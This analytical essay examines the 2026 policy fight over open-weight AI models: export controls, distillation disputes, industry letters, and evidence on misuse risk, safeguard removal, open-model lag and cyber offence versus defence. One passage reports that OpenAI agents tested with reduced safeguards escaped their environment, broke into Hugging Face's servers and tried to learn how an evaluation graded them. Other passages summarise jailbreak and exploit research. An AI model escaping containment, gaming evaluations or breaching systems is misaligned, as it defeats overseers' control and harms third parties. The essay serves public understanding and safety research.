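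The hacking example depends on people fixing the flaws they find, and Seger and colleagues had warned in 2023 that many users never install fixes. Zuckerberg was less sure about biology. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and said that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful cases began to appear, though a company that has published a model's weights can adjust only its next release. His approach is close to the burden of proof that Miles Brundage had objected to in 2025, under which a company keeps releasing models until the danger is obvious.

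### Two months in 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to limit foreign access. Officials had flagged a security vulnerability, but Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The controls forced both models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

While officials were still debating how to make the models available again, the Chinese start-up Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that users compared with Anthropic's slightly older Opus 4.8. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for "cutting each other off left and right". His remark sums up a practical objection that controls on closed models also deny those models to American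 defenders, who are then left with weaker tools than anyone willing to download a Chinese model.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights on 27 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked near the top of several independent indexes. On 20 July Axios reported that Trump administration officials had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models, but that colleagues who feared discouraging innovation had stopped them each time. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes options short of a ban, including procurement rules and security warnings that would put companies off using the models.

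Two days later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He said the company had secretly harvested answers from Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Moonshot denied this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said possible responses included sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence to receive American technology. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) doubted that distillation explained K3's quality and cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, both of whom agreed.

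Ball had been a prominent critic of SB 1047 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and had worked on the AI Action Plan at the White House. He now wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, and predicted that the administration would create a lot of regulatory risk around Chinese ones. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, which had also fought SB 1047, called this a stupid thing to say, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

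Ball's remark is less of a reversal than it sounds. He had objected to a law that would have burdened developers, and he was now making a claim about the effects of open models. A plausible reading is that if customers can download a model nearly as good as the best, the leading labs earn less and have less to spend on the next one. On that reading, he was objecting to open weights because he wants AI to advance quickly, whereas supporters of SB 1047 were worried about catastrophes.

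### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the company's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. The first version had 25 signatories, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and by 2 August there were 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the letter on 27 July.

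| | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Wider access, more competition, more control for customers | Agrees, with competition "at least for some use cases" |
| A ban | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| Risks of release | The developer loses control, and altered copies are hard to trace | The same, and safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Attackers may gain more, especially in biology |
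| Safeguards | More people can find flaws and develop protections | Openness may well make safeguards harder |
| Distillation | A normal technique; use targeted law against unlawful copying | Use targeted law against industrial-scale copying |
| When to act | After "real and demonstrated harms" | After tests, before release |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". A ban on American companies using Chinese models would miss the people he worried about, since terrorists and hostile armies are not American companies. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and for that it made no difference whether the weights were public. He proposed three measures:

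- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop the smuggling
- crack down on industrial-scale distillation
- require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

Amodei rejected the idea that openness "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers, or "necessarily" makes safeguards easier to develop. The letter makes a weaker claim, that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But it discusses cybersecurity and leaves out biology, where Amodei's objection is strongest. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and treatments would take years even in the best case.

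The signatories also had a good recent example. While OpenAI was testing some of its models with reduced safeguards, the models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours. This shows that a defender can badly need an open model, but it is weaker evidence that openness favours defence overall, since OpenAI or Anthropic could have solved the problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted closed model. Uren pointed out that the attack also gave a preview of what capable models do without safeguards, which anyone can remove from an open model.

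The last row of the table matters most for policy. The protections requested in the letter cover harms that have already happened, while Anthropic wanted testing to settle the question before release. This was a change for Anthropic, which in 2024 had asked Wiener for fewer detailed rules enforced before any harm occurred. It now wanted mandatory tests for the whole industry. Amodei also thought the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree at least on biological weapons because they threaten China too.

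### Who stood to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones threaten its prices. It was preparing to go public after being valued at $965 billion in May. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open models, and quoted an investor who expected open models to handle 95% of business requests eventually. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. He also called it hypocritical for Anthropic to train on other people's writing without permission and then object when others train on its models' answers.

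Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies but said this had never been his goal. An anonymous source close to the administration had told Axios that leading labs or their allies lobbied for a ban every few months, but did not name Anthropic. The measures he did propose, particularly the crackdown on distillation, would still help his company.

Nvidia had as much at stake on the other side. It sells the chips that run models, so it profits when thousands of companies run their own, and it would lose sales under Amodei's chip controls. It also publishes open models and has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes them. Microsoft can rent out computers to run open models, and many smaller signatories build their products on them. OpenAI and Google signed even though the letter defended their competitors. They may have agreed with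 it, but by then refusing to sign had also become damaging, as Anthropic was finding out.

### Z.ai's two weeks

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners would get the model first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

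OpenAI had released GPT-2 over nine months and never found a case of its misuse. Z.ai planned to delay its model family by two weeks, although by Z.ai's count the models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. OpenAI had wanted time for study, whereas Z.ai wanted to strengthen its safeguards and give defenders a head start, which is closer to what OpenAI had suggested to NTIA in 2024. Two weeks is too short for experiments like the ones at Cornell. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and argued that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open targets. Some flaws can be repaired in two weeks, but many organisations take longer to install an update.

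Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks, but these safeguards would do little once people had their own copies. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, which can work only if the published weights lack those functions. The company admitted it could not control what people did with the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

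### Government policy by December 2026

In June, President Trump signed an order that let the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House briefed AI companies on a testing scheme. The scheme was voluntary and covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to American media reports cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) described the same exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Officials could extend the tests to open models that made a leap in ability. The EU's AI Act does nearly the reverse by withdrawing its open-source exemption from the most capable models. If tests are meant to catch dangers while the developer can still act, the case for testing is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall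 them after release.

The US government was stricter about Chinese models, but mainly in its own use of them. In late July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek, and it made the order public on 19 October (TechSpot, *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). The department cited data protection and the risk of malware (Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). The data concern applies mostly to DeepSeek's own app, because an agency that runs the weights on its own computers sends no data to DeepSeek.

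Congress was considering further restrictions. A section of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, or any model substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models. Zhou (2026), who describes both bills in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, expected such rules to discourage contractors from using the models at all. The rules would also be hard to enforce because, as the industry letter acknowledged, altered copies are difficult to trace.

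Private companies could still use Chinese open models freely in mid-October. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel had approved putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November it added other companies to the list, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, over suspected diversion of chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

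China's government also had doubts about open weights. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that open-source AI was a "historic opportunity". But within days, reports emerged that the Ministry of Commerce was considering export controls on model weights. These would have stopped foreigners from downloading Chinese models but not from using them over the internet. Uren thought Beijing would not allow powerful models with easily removed safeguards to be distributed freely for long. But Chinese companies had a commercial reason to keep releasing weights. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, had said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models".

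By December the United States had made the most progress on the first two of Amodei's measures. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation, and said in October that it had reduced by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. There was still no mandatory testing, the measure that dealt most directly with open weights, only a voluntary scheme for closed models.

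These steps were already slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but better defences against distillation helped to delay it, and the computing rule could push it into 2027, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times the size. If that is true, limits on computing will slow Chinese open models less than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

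## The factual questions that divide the sides

Amodei and the signatories of the July letter both opposed a ban on open weights, but they disagreed about how much risk a release adds, whether safeguards survive it and who benefits most. They also drew different lessons from how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Researchers have tested parts of all these questions, mostly in biology and hacking.

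### Does a release add risk?

The sides disagree about how much a new open-weight model adds to the search engines, textbooks and older models that someone who wants to do harm already has. Supporters of open weights predict that most releases add little. Critics predict that better models will increasingly let untrained people do what used to take an expert.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to test such claims in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Researchers would name a specific threat, assess how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and only then measure the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. They would also assess how hard the marginal risk is to defend against, and state their assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies against these steps, they found too little evidence to judge the marginal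 risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some studies had shown that a model would give out dangerous information but had not checked whether a web search would turn up the same information.

This method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged in preliminary assessments that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people.

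The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, replies that small increments add up. Suppose each release raises the number of people who can carry out some attack by 10%. Each release looks minor compared with the one before, but after seven the number has nearly doubled. OpenAI's credibility ratings for GPT-2 had the same problem in 2019. One remedy is to also compare every release with what was possible on a fixed date, though the latest developer would then take the blame for risks that earlier ones created and nobody can now undo. A company deciding whether to publish a model has reason to look at the added risk, but a government planning its defences needs to know the total.

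The best direct measurement comes from biology. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus, either with help from AI models or with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

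This result counts against claims that the chatbots of 2025 could turn novices into virologists. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also can't show the effect of later models, and the best open models of 2026 are stronger than those the novices used. People with some laboratory training might also benefit more from AI than novices did.

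A larger trial could settle the question for one model at a time. One group would get the newest open model with its refusals removed, and the other would get the internet and the models already public. If the first group completed clearly more of the work, the release would have added risk. Researchers would need to repeat the trial for each generation of models and always use harmless stand-ins for the real task.

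### Can safety survive publication?

Opponents of release expect safeguards to fail once people have the weights. Supporters mostly concede that trained refusals will fail, but think a developer can test for the worst case before publishing the weights, or train a model that never learns the dangerous material.

The evidence on refusals favours the opponents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten tasks to build working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because CAISI did not test copies with their refusals removed.

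Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Blanco (2026) points out in *GLM-5.3* that the simulation ran no code, so it measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether an attack would have succeeded.

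Z.ai had promised in August to screen risky requests on its own service. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, later used GLM-5.3 to attack web browsers, and no company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, stopped them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers were doing legitimate security work, and a host would have had trouble telling them from criminals. Developers of closed models have the same trouble, but they can at least review their records and ban an account.

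OpenAI assumed that gpt-oss's safeguards would fail and measured what an attacker could then do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares other models with copies of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be dangerous. The copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology they did slightly better than other open models, but not by enough to advance what open models could do overall.

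OpenAI has more skill and computing power than nearly any attacker, so its result is a good estimate of the worst case in August 2025. It is a weaker guide to later years, because people can apply new training methods and tools to the same weights. The result was also reassuring because gpt-oss was not very dangerous to begin with. A developer can use a test like this to decide whether to publish a model, but the test does not make a stronger model safe.

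Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might make open-weight models harder to misuse. EleutherAI, the collective that Connor Leahy co-founded, tested this with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of several small models did little harm to their other abilities. The models also resisted later training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, outperforming earlier protections by more than a factor of ten. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example by a search tool.

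Moonshot has since tried filtering on a near-frontier model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from its training data and published the weights on 4 November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the model's scores on one hacking test.

| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
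| K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% |

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The model fails twice as many of the tasks as it would have otherwise, but it is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Filtering probably works better in biology because much of the danger there lies in specific facts that a developer can leave out. Hacking mainly requires skill at programming, which Moonshot's customers want the model to have.

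Moonshot's scores are also for the model before anyone has tried to retrain it. Filtering would be a proven safeguard if skilled outsiders with the weights, internet access and a realistic budget tried and failed to restore the missing ability in a near-frontier model.

### How far behind are open models?

People on both sides cite the lag between closed and open models. Those who favour delay treat it as time to prepare, while opponents of restrictions argue that a short lag means withholding a model achieves little. *When guardrails go wrong*, a July 2026 essay defending open models, said they had "almost caught up" with closed ones.

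AISI measures an open model's lag by finding a closed model that does about as well and comparing their release dates. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, some needing only a general technical background and others a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated break-ins, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

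AISI gave less weight to the break-in results because it had only a few simulated networks, and nobody was defending them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long break-in attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with an open model, which narrows the practical gap further.

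CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were similar. It rated the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, which put it four months behind, and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, which put it six months behind. The gap depended heavily on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

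AISI's figures do not cover Kimi K3, which it planned to test next, or GLM-5.3. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most capable open model in hacking so far. According to Blanco, CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. The research group Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months in hacking, based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

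| Measured by | Open models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI, via Blanco | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus, via The Decoder | Leading open models | Hacking | 5.7 |
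| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |

These figures agree well enough to rule out both a lag of years and a tie. They do not clearly show that the lag is still shrinking, because Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 is at the top of AISI's range for GLM-5.2. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, so a lag of that many months means that open models can complete tasks only about half as long.

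Two kinds of error push estimates of the lag in opposite directions. *How far behind are open models?* describes one of them, a winner's curse in which the first model to pass a given score has often been lucky. If testers try more closed models than open ones, the closed ones will get lucky more often, and the lag will look longer than it is.

Memorised answers can make the lag between open and closed models look too short. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had drawn on code memorised in training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the comparison is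 uncertain. Irregular also ran 13 simulated attacks that depended more on planning. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

The lag matters because closed developers can let defenders use a new ability before everyone has it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, and trusted partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Suppose a closed model gains such an ability in January, and an organisation with early access needs six months to find the flaws in its software, fix them and install the fixes. It finishes in July. If open models lag by ten months, they catch up in November, four months after the organisation has finished. If they lag by four months, they catch up in May, and the organisation is exposed for two months. Organisations without early access start later and are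 exposed for longer.

In Lawfare in June, Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on strengthening government and private systems. Even a four-month lag is useful if someone does that work in the meantime.

Running the same unpublished tests on every leading model on the day of its release would settle how long open models take to match closed ones and whether that lag is shrinking. The testers would need to try as hard as a well-funded attacker would to get the best performance out of open models.

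### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Seger and colleagues expected publication to help attackers more than defenders, while Zuckerberg and the signatories of the July letter expected defenders with equally good models to keep up. GLM-5.3 is the best test of these predictions so far because its abilities are close to those of the model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April.

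Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. According to Blanco's account of their report, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts against Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On another set of tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but added that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI and Japan's institute also found a large improvement in hacking ability.

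Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3, answered on 6 October. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He argued that people who warned of catastrophe had made a prediction that events could disprove, and that they were "set up to be wrong".

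Within weeks, a rush of critical flaws was announced in widely used software, including GitLab, in what people called Black October. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then had a major security incident. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was "nervous about it". He now thought "fine" understated how expensive and turbulent the period ahead would be for anyone who had not expected it. He still distinguished between technology companies working harder to keep people secure and public infrastructure failing.

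Black October is ambiguous evidence. Defenders who find a flaw usually announce it once they have a fix, while attackers keep it secret, so a wave of announcements may mean that defenders are using AI well. But attackers can also use each fix to learn where to look.

Ament and colleagues measured that second effect. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before the fixed version reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Building each one took at most two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole project. The same approach failed against Chrome after similar spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions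 also needed a separate, previously unknown flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

This supports Seger and colleagues' worry about slow fixes and adds a point they had not stressed, that publishing a fix can itself put users in danger until they receive it. Defenders can reduce this danger by keeping fixes private until they ship or by shipping them faster. Lambert pointed out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Ament and colleagues made no claim about which side gains more overall.

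Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in is the best-known example on the defenders' side. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents took part in the break-in, trying to learn how an evaluation was grading them. *When guardrails go wrong* cites the investigation as a clear example of open models making defence easier. But it is a single case, and the investigation took place after the attack had succeeded.

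Joshua Saxe (2026), who used to lead work on AI security at Meta, gives more general reasons to expect defenders to gain. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it, while skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to what they can do. Yet in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that criminals can run open models privately and manage teams of hacking agents with nobody watching. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*, he discussed why AI had so far favoured defenders and how governments would turn open models into weapons. He argues that the outcome depends on how fast each side adopts the technology, which would make these views compatible.

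The shortage of reported attacks is weaker evidence for Lambert's side than it looks. A victim can often tell what an intruder took but not which model the intruder used. When someone misuses a closed model, the developer may notice and publish a report, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Nobody keeps such records for a model on a criminal's own computer. Lambert observed that public reports link closed models to most known AI attacks, but one would expect this even if attackers preferred open ones. If investigators could trace only one serious attack in ten to a particular model, there would be a 59% chance that they had traced none of the first five.

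The lack of reports counts against the most extreme predictions. If hackers had shut down hospitals or power grids across a country, people would know about it even if they didn't know which model was responsible. So far the evidence fits more frequent attacks and much harder work for defenders, but it doesn't show how much of either is due to open weights.

Better records could help show whether open-weight models do more for cyberattackers or for defenders. If police and security firms routinely examined the machines they seized from attackers and published which models they found, researchers could compare losses before and after each major release. They would also need to know how many attacks defenders had prevented with the same models. These records would not address Amodei's concern about biology, where an attacker might need to succeed only once.
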